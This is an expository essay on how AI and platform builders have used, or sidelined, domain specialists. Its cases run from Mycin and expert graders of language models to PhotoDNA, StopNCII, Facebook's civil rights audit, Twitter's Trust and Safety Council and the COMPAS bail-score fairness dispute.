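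Ribes and colleagues trace this pattern through artificial intelligence, software engineering and science policy. One of their AI examples is Mycin. In work published in 1980, van Melle removed Mycin's rules about infections and kept the part of the program that did the reasoning. Other researchers then filled this version, called eMycin for "empty Mycin", with rules about lung function tests, psychiatric drugs and structural engineering.

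Removing the medical content from Mycin to make eMycin took some effort. The code referred to "the patient", which van Melle changed to more general terms such as "the case". Some medical knowledge was outside the rules, and he had to rewrite it or work around it. eMycin was therefore general partly because van Melle had edited the medicine out, which is boundary-work done in software. But it also ran on a structural engineering problem, so there was some evidence that it was general.

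The go-between decides what form the specialists' knowledge will take. The specialists often cannot read the result, so they cannot tell whether it is faithful to what they said. Ribes and colleagues ask who could judge this, since that requires a command of both the subject and the software. One answer is to train people in both. In 2018 the president of MIT announced a billion-dollar college that would educate "bilinguals", people in fields such as biology or history who are also skilled in computing. Collins and Evans would say that these people have at least interactional expertise in one field and contributory expertise in the other.

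In the 1960s, some computer scientists tried to define the domain of their own field, but Ribes remarked on a historians' mailing list that nobody seemed to do so any more. By 2016, funding rules treated domain scientists as a separate group. The US National Science Foundation invited proposals on the foundations of data science and told applicants that domain scientists "should serve as a resource". It warned that a project focused too narrowly on one domain might not appeal to the reviewers, who would be mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists.

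This argument traces a way of thinking through papers, programs and policy documents, and does not measure what specialists gained or lost. Funders have often promised that computing and the field it works with will both benefit, but Ribes and colleagues found no research that had systematically checked whether they do.

### How developers treat specialists

Most developers no longer write rules by hand, but they still need specialists to supply or label the examples that programs learn from. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated specialists, including farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the people in the field, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or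 unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, because it uses only a small part of what the specialists know. For example, a farmer who has to photograph 50 leaves a day might know that the disease shows first on the underside of the leaf, but have no chance to mention it.

The interviews are good evidence of the developers' attitudes, which reflect poorly on them. They cannot show whether the developers' complaints were fair, and some field workers probably did cut corners. But developers also contribute to bad data. A year earlier, Sambasivan and others had interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States and found that 92% had experienced a "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data compounds and causes failures later. The researchers blamed this on the low value AI developers put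 on data quality.

Developers may still expect specialists to take responsibility for the results. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), based on interviews with 17 practitioners, found a trend of deferring responsibility to domain experts and users. If both findings hold for the same project, a radiologist may be held responsible for a program's mistakes without having had a say in what it looks for.

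Researchers are often vague about who the experts are. Of the 112 papers that Díaz and Smith reviewed, 51 gave no explicit criteria for expertise. In one of them, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When papers made the basis clear, it was usually a degree, a certificate or a job. Some teams took more care. One wanted maintenance engineers with more than ten years' experience, and another asked clinicians who had managed patients with sepsis to make decisions in simulated cases instead of following the guidelines.

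Only 18 of the papers involved experts in more than one phase of the work. Díaz and Smith searched only titles, so they missed papers that discuss experts but don't mention them in the title. Some experiments also need nothing from an expert except a correct label, but readers still need to know who chose that label. A classifier that detects signs of abuse in children's injuries could reflect the judgment of experienced paediatricians or second-year students, and the word "expert" would cover both.

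Specialists are also frequently absent when researchers explain what a system is good for. According to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025), machine learning papers often claim social benefits but support them only with scores on standard datasets. A medical model's accuracy does not show that patients do better when their doctors use it. The paper rejects the defence that machine learning researchers develop general methods and have no training in social questions. That defence would be reasonable if a researcher had made no claim about patients, but it is weaker if the researcher used such a claim to win funding.

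### Two projects at a fashion company

Some developers do learn from specialists. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, follows an AI team at a large fashion company, which they call Weave, from 2019 to 2023. The team had no authority over other departments, so their staff didn't have to give it any time.

In the first project, the team built a tool to decide how many of each product to send to each store. Employees called allocators made these decisions for the company, which distributed about 5,000 products a week to some 180 stores in North America. They did little else, the job clearly belonged to them, and they all did it in much the same way. The developers soon knew whom to ask, and they learned more from each conversation. The company adopted the tool widely.

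The second project was a tool to plan how many staff each store needed at different times. Store managers did some of this planning, but their main job was to increase sales, and they planned in different ways. It was unclear who was responsible for the decisions. The developers went back and forth between groups that gave them conflicting information, and eventually senior management told them to stop.

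The same developers used the same methods in both projects, and the success came first, so inexperience does not explain the failure. Two projects at one company cannot establish a general rule, and staff planning may be a harder problem. Still, the comparison suggests that the way an organisation divides up work may cause difficulties for developers, even when everyone is polite and willing to help.

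Many AI harms resemble the second project. If a pupil at the school is in danger, a counsellor, a teacher, a nurse, her parents and sometimes the police may be involved, and each sees a different part of the problem. Social workers in child-welfare systems also share their cases with courts, doctors and schools. A developer who consulted only one counsellor would repeat the mistake of the expert-system builders who relied on a single expert.

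### The builders' case

Developers have good reasons for some of these habits, because specialists disagree with each other and a program has to give an answer. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* describes experts' knowledge as personal, dependent on context and fallible. According to the review, making experts agree can also introduce errors, and one researcher it cites argues that builders should not demand consistency at all. That may be sensible advice for someone studying experts, but it is less helpful to a developer whose program has to recommend one antibiotic.

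Skilled people also often cannot explain what they do. After years of writing rules, Clancey concluded that written descriptions guide skilled work but are not the skill itself. Shoppers can fail a mathematics test about prices and still judge well in the store by comparing the packages. Watching people at work would reveal some of what they cannot explain, but it would not help with specialists who withhold what they know because they fear the program will replace them, a problem Narayanan and colleagues also mention.

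Builders can also point to their results. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken programs with human knowledge written into them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A system that learns from examples also avoids much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because it can pick up patterns that no expert has put into words. The record supports Sutton's argument on the narrow question of how to make a program perform well.

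Specialists still matter after that, because someone has to decide which examples are correct and what the program is for. But the change also made a program's conclusions harder to explain, a problem Mycin's builders had foreseen. They chose rules over statistics largely so that the program could explain its conclusions and would not be a "black box". Doctors who disagreed with one of Mycin's rules could read it and say what was wrong with it, whereas with a trained model they can show that an answer is wrong but have no rule to correct.

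### Specialists who grade the models

Companies now hire specialists to write, mark and test the answers of language models. The work ranges from checking translations to judging a chatbot's medical advice, as some clinicians do. Firms that recruit for it have posted hundreds of thousands of advertisements for highly skilled "AI tutors" and "trainers". An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center analysed thousands of postings from one of these firms, Mindrift, and found that the postings did not promise work. The reporters concluded that such firms use their pool of sign-ups to win contracts from large technology companies.

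AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their study covers data workers in general, not only specialists, and describes them as making essential contributions to the large companies' models while working for a complicated web of contractors. A union has an interest in finding poor conditions, and 160 people are a small sample of the workforce.

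Graders have limited epistemic authority. They may settle whether an answer is right, but someone else has usually chosen the questions and written the marking scheme. A psychologist with no guaranteed hours has little incentive to complain that the scheme omits the injury she sees most often, and may have nobody to complain to. The team that built DisaBench, by contrast, helped decide which disability harms the test should cover.

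## Child-safety, victim-support and civil rights advisers at the platforms, 2009 to 2022

The specialists who grade language models rarely choose the questions, but social media companies had tried other ways of using outside specialists years earlier. Their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of the companies' services, relied on a child-protection organisation for lists of illegal images and asked victim-support groups and civil rights lawyers for advice. Some of these outsiders decided what the software would look for, while others met with the companies but had no vote.

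### PhotoDNA

In 2003 the US Attorney General, John Ashcroft, asked executives of the largest technology companies to find a way to remove sexual images of children from their networks. Five years later they had not agreed on a tool. Microsoft then invited Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College computer scientist who studied how to tell whether a digital photograph is authentic, to a yearly meeting of about a dozen of the companies.

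Companies could already find exact copies of a picture by comparing hashes, short strings of numbers that a program computes from a file. With the usual kinds of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different result. People who trade abuse images resize them and save them in new formats, so most copies went undetected. According to Microsoft (2009), its researchers noticed this weakness while working with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit that collects reports of such images.

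Their solution, PhotoDNA, gives similar hashes to pictures that look alike. Microsoft has never published the full method, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from public information:

1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the small picture into 36 overlapping squares, each six pixels wide.
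3. In each square it measures how sharply the brightness rises and falls, across and down, and records the result as four numbers between 0 and 255. The 36 squares give 144 numbers, which are the hash.
4. It calculates the distance between this hash and each hash on a list of known abuse images, and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold.

The program calculates the ordinary geometric distance between two hashes by subtracting one from the other, number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* illustrates this with a toy hash of three numbers, the average red, green and blue in a picture. A photograph of a welder has the hash (92, 88, 73). A resized copy might have the hash (91, 88, 73), which is a distance of 1, while a photograph of a sunflower, at (155, 153, 17), is about 106 away. A threshold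 of 10 would match the copy to the original but not the sunflower. A real hash needs many more than three numbers to tell billions of pictures apart.

Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures. In Steinebach's tests, PhotoDNA recognised compressed pictures well but cropped ones badly. Recognising pictures that had lost one row and one column of pixels required a threshold between 125 and 150, and for nine rows and columns it required one between 225 and 250. Steinebach knew of no official threshold, so each company or police force that uses the program has to choose its own.

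Even so, matching makes far fewer mistakes than a classifier. In his testimony to Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) put PhotoDNA's expected error rate at about one in 50 billion. Facebook received about a billion uploads a day, so at that rate PhotoDNA would make one false match every 50 days. Farid compared this with a classifier Facebook had demonstrated that year, which told broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy and would make 90 million mistakes over a billion pictures. But Farid helped to develop PhotoDNA, and Steinebach thought an even lower error rate from NCMEC was perhaps unrealistic. The dispute over the reliability of hashes grew much larger once governments proposed scanning private messages.

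PhotoDNA can find only pictures that somebody has already identified. In *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*, Farid recalls that the team chose to accept this limit. Victims had described lifelong trauma from the continued sharing of pictures of their abuse, on top of the abuse itself, so stopping known pictures would help them. The technology of the time could not recognise every new picture, and the team also wanted a tool that companies would agree to install.

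NCMEC's staff had reviewed almost 30 million images and videos since 2003 and knew that many of the worst surfaced repeatedly, but they could not search billions of uploads for them. Microsoft's researchers and Farid, who could build the search, needed a reliable list of what to search for. When the interviewer in SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021) described Farid as widely credited with inventing PhotoDNA, Farid replied that it had been a collaboration with Microsoft.

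NCMEC and the engineers needed only a little of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. NCMEC could hand over hashes without understanding the mathematics, and the engineers could use them without training in child protection. It also helped that hardly anyone disputed what the harm was. For few of the harms that people now attribute to AI can the work be divided so clearly between technical and domain experts.

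NCMEC could not make any company use PhotoDNA. American law required companies to report abuse images they found, but not to look for them. Microsoft gave the program away, and Facebook adopted it in May 2011, according to The Next Web's *Facebook combats child pornography with Microsoft's PhotoDNA* (2011). By the time of Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013), Google and Twitter were using it or planning to. In 2018 PhotoDNA matches produced more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports NCMEC received.

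Farid blames the years of delay on a lack of will. He thinks the companies feared that once they had shown they could remove these images, they would have no excuse for tolerating other abuse. That is a guess about their motives, and Microsoft says it had been working with police and child advocates since 2003. But Farid and Microsoft had a working system within a year of starting, so it is hard to blame the technology for the delay.

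### Changing the names

In its 2009 announcement, Microsoft called the pictures "child pornography", as did NCMEC's chief executive. Child-protection organisations increasingly objected to this wording. ICMEC Australia's *Words Matter* (2023) explains that the term implies some consent, which a child can never give.

In 2014 ECPAT, a network of groups that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children, started a working group on terminology with United Nations bodies and charities such as Save the Children. On 28 January 2016 the group adopted the Luxembourg Guidelines, which led many organisations to replace "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM. The guidelines also discourage the terms "child prostitution" and "child sex tourism".

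Their supporters expected practical benefits. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Universally agreed terminology* describes how cross-border investigations and prosecutions can suffer when countries use one term for different crimes. Agreed definitions would help with that whichever words were chosen. Changing the word did less, since a photograph of a child being raped was illegal under either name. Official titles were slow to change. When Maud de Boer-Buquicchio welcomed the guidelines as a UN expert, her title was Special Rapporteur on the Sale of Children, Child Prostitution and Child Pornography. Police guidance did change, and INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* now refers officers to the guidelines and covers AI-generated material.

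The argument over the term "revenge porn" was more about what the law covered. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, object that the phrase focuses on the perpetrator's motive instead of the victim's injury. People also share intimate pictures for money, for a laugh or to impress friends, and hackers steal them from strangers. The word "porn" also misled legislators. In England and Wales, some proposals at first required the picture to be pornographic or the perpetrator to be seeking sexual gratification. The law on voyeurism had similar conditions, which left many women without a remedy when a man photographed up their skirts in public.

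The law professors McGlynn and Rackley took the phrase "image-based sexual abuse" from a news report and developed it with help from survivors and support workers. They define it as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images". The definition includes secretly taken and digitally manipulated pictures, and it applies to people who forward a picture as well as those who first post it. They do not argue that every such act should be a crime.

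They told the Scottish Parliament's Justice Committee about the problem in 2015. The committee accepted that "revenge porn" was a bad name, but recommended "non-consensual sharing of intimate images", which leaves out making the images. Australia's *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Bill 2017* also concerned sharing, though it covered threats to post an image too. It let the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order an image's removal.

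The older name's one advantage was that the public knew it. McGlynn and Rackley kept using it in articles for general readers, and Britain's main support service is still called the Revenge Porn Helpline.

Any definition of image abuse will miss some cases. Facebook's head of global safety, Antigone Davis, described a woman in India who reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man, both fully clothed (Solon and Ingram, 2019, *Inside Facebook's efforts to stop revenge porn before it spreads*). Somebody had sent it to her family and employer to harass her, but Facebook's policy, which was about nudity, did not cover it. A law against sharing "private sexual images" might not cover it either.

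### The Australian pilot and StopNCII

By 2017 Facebook was using hashes to block further copies of intimate pictures that users had reported, but this did not help a woman whose former partner was threatening to post one. In November the company announced a pilot in Australia for people in her position, and Davis explained the process in *The Facts*. The woman would fill in a form on the eSafety Commissioner's website and send the picture to herself on Messenger. The commissioner's office would alert Facebook without seeing the picture. A trained Facebook employee would look at it and make a hash to block later uploads. Once she had deleted the picture from the conversation, Facebook would delete its own copy.

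Much of the press treated this as a joke. CBS ran the headline "Facebook: send us your naked photos to stop revenge porn". Davis responded with endorsements from specialists who had advised on the scheme, including Danielle Citron, a law professor who had written a book on online harassment, and Cindy Southworth, who had founded a project on technology and domestic violence. Southworth wrote that only people who had tried to leave a violent, controlling partner could understand how frightened victims were of what he might share.

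Security researchers had a different complaint, asking why the picture had to leave the woman's phone if Facebook needed only the hash. Vanessa Teague, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, told Computerworld that the scheme turned a fear of future harm into an actual invasion of privacy. Pursuit (2017), the university's magazine, added that Facebook could not guarantee that none of its system administrators would see the pictures. Some victims would not have a copy to submit, because someone else had taken the photograph. Others might feel they had to keep an archive of compromising pictures in case they needed one.

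Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos, replied that if the hashing program ran on people's phones, abusers could study it and learn to alter pictures so that it missed them, or to make innocent pictures match. The researchers cited Kerckhoffs's principle, that a code should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. They suspected that Facebook was protecting a valuable algorithm.

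The principle does not fit well here, because this kind of hash has no secret key. Steinebach explains that designers build such hashes to survive ordinary editing, not deliberate attacks, and researchers have since made pairs of different pictures with matching PhotoDNA hashes. Stamos therefore had a point. But the pilot was mainly for people whose former partners might post a picture, and few of those partners could have carried out such an attack. The researchers also noted that anyone could find the system's weak spots by uploading altered pictures until one got through.

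Facebook changed part of the process in 2018. People would now upload the picture through a one-time link, and the company would delete it within seven days. An employee still had to look at it, because otherwise anybody could have submitted a news photograph and had Facebook block it. The eSafety Commissioner's office said in the same week that Facebook was still working through its feedback and that the pilot had not gone live.

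Facebook's researchers also spent that year interviewing ten American victims and support groups in eight countries. Victims found the reporting process confusing and cold. The company put reports of intimate images in the same urgent queue as reports of self-harm, and removed a line advising people never to share anything they would not want others to see. Radha Plumb, who led the research, said the advice was true but little help to someone whose pictures had already been shared. Facebook didn't do everything the victims wanted. Katelyn Bowden, who founded a victims' group after strangers posted nude pictures of her, asked for more human moderators and thought the company was "looking for a technical solution to a human problem". In late 2019 users of Instagram and Messenger still had no specific way to report these images.

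The evidence supported both sides of the argument about the pilot. The security researchers had identified what would put some victims off, but the victims' advocates were right that others would accept the risk. Iyengar and Nain (2019) reported in *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* that victims generally wanted the option but few had used it. Many had not heard of it, and many were uneasy about sending pictures to strangers. Nicole Brzyski, whose former partner had posted pictures of her and her husband, never submitted them because she was afraid they would leak again. Yet the Revenge Porn Helpline directed more than 400 people to the tool in a year, and its manager described their relief as immense.

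In December 2021 the helpline launched StopNCII.org (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images). *Strengthening Our Efforts Against the Spread of Non-Consensual Intimate Images* (Davis, 2021) explains that the hash is now made on the person's own device, as Teague had suggested, and only the hash leaves it. Meta, as Facebook's parent company was now called, paid for the work and supplied technical expertise, while a victim-support charity ran the service. More than 50 other organisations joined at the launch.

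The new design still checked for misuse, but at a later stage. According to the Revenge Porn Helpline (2021), a moderator looks at a picture only when someone uploads a match, and removes it if it is intimate. So a woman whose former partner never posts the picture never has to show it to a stranger.

Some of the objections from 2017 still applied. A person must have a copy of the picture to make the hash, and only participating companies check for it. These have included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and OnlyFans. SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, has counted more than 434,000 hashes since the launch, so people are using the service, but the count doesn't show how many uploads it has stopped. It may also be possible to reconstruct a picture from its hash. Steinebach mentions experiments that did this with PhotoDNA hashes, though the programs may have relied mostly on other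 pictures they had learned from.

### Facebook's safety board and the civil rights audit

Facebook set up its Safety Advisory Board in December 2009 with five internet-safety organisations, including Common Sense Media, ConnectSafely and Childnet International. Facebook consulted them but made the decisions itself. The advice was private, so outsiders could not easily tell what the board asked for or which requests Facebook turned down.

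The civil rights audit was much more open. Civil rights groups and members of Congress had pressed for it, and in May 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead it. She worked with Megan Cacace and other lawyers from the firm Relman Colfax. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) reports that they gathered concerns from more than 100 organisations. Facebook gave them three full-time staff, part of the time of at least 15 other employees, and access to executives under its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. The company had not at first agreed to publish any reports, but published them after pressure from advocates.

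The auditors got much of what they asked for. Facebook widened its ban on voter suppression to cover threats that voting will lead to trouble with the police. It adopted a policy against interference with the 2020 census and banned explicit praise of white nationalism. It also agreed to hire a vice-president for civil rights, having acknowledged that nobody in its senior leadership had expertise in the subject. One of the biggest product changes came from a court settlement in March 2019, when Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing their audience by age, gender or postcode.

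In 2020 Facebook refused to give the auditors what they wanted most, stricter treatment of politicians' posts. In May President Trump published two posts about postal voting that the auditors considered voter suppression, and a third that they considered violent or hateful. Facebook decided that none of them broke its rules and left them up. It had already exempted politicians from fact-checking, arguing that the public should see what they say unless the risk of harm outweighs the public interest. In a speech in October 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had defended free expression as the company's guiding principle.

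Murphy and Cacace replied that Facebook was willing to restrict false claims about vaccines and Covid-19, and that exempting politicians gave the most powerful speakers the most freedom. They also thought the company had not sought enough civil rights expertise before deciding.

Part of this dispute was about facts that the auditors knew better than Zuckerberg, such as whether telling people that postal ballots are illegal will stop some of them voting. The rest was about how to weigh that harm against a president's freedom to speak and the public's interest in hearing him. Murphy had worked on both civil rights and free speech and was well placed to advise, but her expertise could not settle the question, and the decision was Zuckerberg's because he ran the company. He announced new rules on election posts in June, while civil rights groups were organising an advertiser boycott, but the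 three posts stayed up.

The auditors also asked for every product to have a civil rights review by people who could pause its launch. Facebook added civil rights questions to some of its existing product reviews, all but one of which were voluntary. PBS noted that the company did not have to follow any of the recommendations. Sandberg (2020) wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* that the two-year process had had a profound effect.

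A company can use advisers as cover, pointing to the consultation while carrying on as before. Murphy was open to that suspicion because Facebook had hired her and she had agreed to keep consulting for it. But in her report she called some of its decisions "vexing and heartbreaking", which suggests that Facebook wanted more than cover. The endorsements of the Australian pilot are a more awkward case, because Davis used them to defend a design that Meta later replaced. Citron, however, thought the press had treated Facebook unfairly, and no other large platform offered victims anything similar at the time.

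### Twitter's Trust and Safety Council

Twitter announced its Trust and Safety Council in February 2016, after years of complaints about harassment. The council began with more than 40 organisations and experts from 13 regions, according to Space Daily's *Twitter looks to outside help in fighting abuse*. Members included the Anti-Defamation League and the Center for Democracy & Technology. PBS reported that they also included the National Network to End Domestic Violence and Feminist Frequency, whose founder had been the target of a long campaign of abuse.

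Critics attacked the choice of members and the secrecy. *New 'Trust and Safety Council'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, complained that virtually none of the members were free speech organisations. The complaint was a little unfair to the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for free expression online, but most members did specialise in harm. In openDemocracy's *Just another 'black box'*, a critic called the approach "more problematic than adequate".

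Members asked for a wider range of voices and deeper conversations, and Twitter agreed to split the council into groups by subject. One group, on child exploitation, included NCMEC. By 2022 the council had about 100 member organisations. Silicon Republic (2022) reports that the council advised on features such as Safety Mode. Its members were volunteers and did not make decisions about individual posts or accounts.

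Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He said he would form a new council to help make major decisions about content, but dropped the idea. On 8 December three members of the existing council resigned, saying that users' safety was declining. Musk then amplified criticism of them and of Twitter's former managers, and wrote that "they" had refused to act on child exploitation for years. The three then received abuse, and other members asked the company to stop misrepresenting what the council did.

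On 12 December, less than an hour before a planned meeting, Twitter dissolved the council by email. The company said the council was "not the best structure" for bringing in outside views (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022, *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council*). Patricia Cartes, who had set up the council as a Twitter employee, said its end meant there were "no more checks and balances".

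Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was "purely advisory", sixteen former members said in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022). It had no say in how Twitter dealt with illegal content or how much it spent on doing so. They also said the new owners had never consulted the full council. The council could warn the company but not restrain it, and its members were still publicly blamed for decisions they had not made. Anyone who joins such a council, including the one OpenAI formed in 2025 to advise on its chatbots, runs the same risk.

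NCMEC lost its seat along with everyone else. But Twitter still had to send NCMEC reports of any child abuse images it found, because an Act of Congress required it to.

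## Civil rights groups and statisticians on bail risk scores, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, civil rights advocates tried to persuade judges, legislators and foundations that statistical scores should not help decide who is jailed before trial. Technical experts disagreed with one another about the scores, and some sided with the advocates.

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts demand money as a guarantee that the defendant will come back, so people who cannot pay stay in jail while richer people accused of the same crime go home. Many reformers wanted to end money bail, and some proposed that judges rely instead on an estimate of each defendant's risk.

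### How a bail score works

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. One prominent tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that the tool's designers appear to have estimated how strongly each fact correlated with these outcomes, then rounded the weights to whole numbers to make scoring easy.

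*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the PSA gives a judge a six-level score for missing court, another for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A further formula turns these into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release on a signature. The formula takes account of how much misbehaviour the local authorities will tolerate, so this is the step at which they choose which errors to accept. The judge can still ignore the recommendation.

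COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, relies on a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they arrive at the jail. It rates them from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The company has published little about the formula. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it, including Hany Farid of PhotoDNA, concluded that it behaves much like a simple weighted sum.

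### Broward County

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation arguing that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff's office, and kept the 11,757 whom the office had scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample they checked.

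ProPublica's main comparison covered the 7,214 people for whom it had two years of records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets, and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
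| Rated medium or high despite no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low despite a new arrest (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest among those rated medium or high (precision) | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

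Northpointe, later renamed equivant, said that a given rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It adds that predictive modelling is a specialised field and that using and interpreting such models requires a solid understanding of its techniques. This argument fits Gieryn's idea of boundary-work, though the company's statistical point was correct. Hamilton, who analysed the rhetoric of the dispute in the UC Davis Law Review Online, lists conflict of interest among its omissions.

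Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, who did not sell COMPAS, also supported Northpointe. They reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to Community Resources for Justice, which was connected to Bechtel's institute. ProPublica replied that it had never disputed that 60% of higher-risk ratings were right, and that its concern was how the wrong ratings were distributed between black and white defendants.

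Both sides paid less attention to sex. Among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61% of men but only 48% of women were arrested again within two years. Northpointe held that a rating should mean the same for everyone, and the score did not meet that standard for women. The company sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also misapplied the two-year cut-off, which inflated the share of people who reoffended from 36% to 45%. Correcting this hardly changes the false positive and miss rates, which were the story's main focus, but it lowers precision. With the corrected share and the same error rates, about 52% of the medium and high ratings would have been right, instead of 61%, which makes COMPAS look slightly worse.

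### Why the measures conflict

Two sets of researchers soon showed that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used a short formula that follows from simple counts of people.

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that will reoffend. In a group of N people, p × N will reoffend, and the score correctly flags all of them except those it misses, which makes p × N × (1 − miss rate). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so every correct flag comes with (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people whom the score wrongly flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

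false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
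| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The score is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high score. This gap follows from the groups' different reoffending rates, even if nobody put racial prejudice into the formula. While those rates differ, the gap can close only if precision or the miss rate also differs between the groups.

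Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about the scores themselves, without any cut-off between high and low. They considered three conditions:

- Among people with a given score, the same share should reoffend in each group, and that share should match the score. This is calibration.
- People who will not reoffend should have the same average score in each group.
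- People who will reoffend should have the same average score in each group.

A risk score can meet all three fairness conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate, so the conflict remains even if courts stop using the software. Kleinberg and his co-authors declined to recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

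Someone still has to choose a measure of fairness, and which one a person prefers depends on their role. A judge has good reason to want a score to mean the same for every defendant, and a defendant who would have caused no trouble if released has good reason to care about the chance of getting a high score anyway. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

Chouldechova also calculated that, in Broward County, keeping precision equal while lowering the black false positive rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. It might be better in some cases to give up equal precision, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. That would reduce the gap in errors, but a court would then be treating the same score differently according to a defendant's race, which raises legal questions that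 statisticians cannot answer.

The harm from unequal error rates depends on what a court does with a high score. Chouldechova modelled a sentencing rule that gives high scorers the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between black and white defendants is then the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. If a high score instead leads to extra help, such as drug treatment, the same gap in error rates is much less harmful.

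### What an arrest measures

Both proofs start from base rates, which in the Broward data were rates of arrest. Chouldechova pointed out that the police solve 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so much reoffending never appears in the data. If the police catch one group more often than another, fairness tests that rely on arrests may be misleading.

Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants in each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each commit a new offence. The police arrest 300 of the offenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 200 in the other. The measured reoffending rates are therefore 30% and 20%, and a score perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. No fairness measure would reveal the problem, because they all use the same arrest data.

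Civil rights groups made this their main argument and concluded that courts should not use the scores. In July 2017, Human Rights Watch (2017) told two organisations campaigning against money bail that it agreed with seven of their eight principles but advised against profile-based risk assessment. Rights specialists were divided at that point, as five organisations of public defenders and other defence lawyers had endorsed validated scores that May.

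That November the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law at New York University's law school brought experts together for two days to discuss definitions of algorithmic fairness from the standpoint of racial justice. According to their report, *What Does Fairness Look Like?* (2018), the participants had expertise in mathematical prediction, civil rights, running pretrial services and criminal law.

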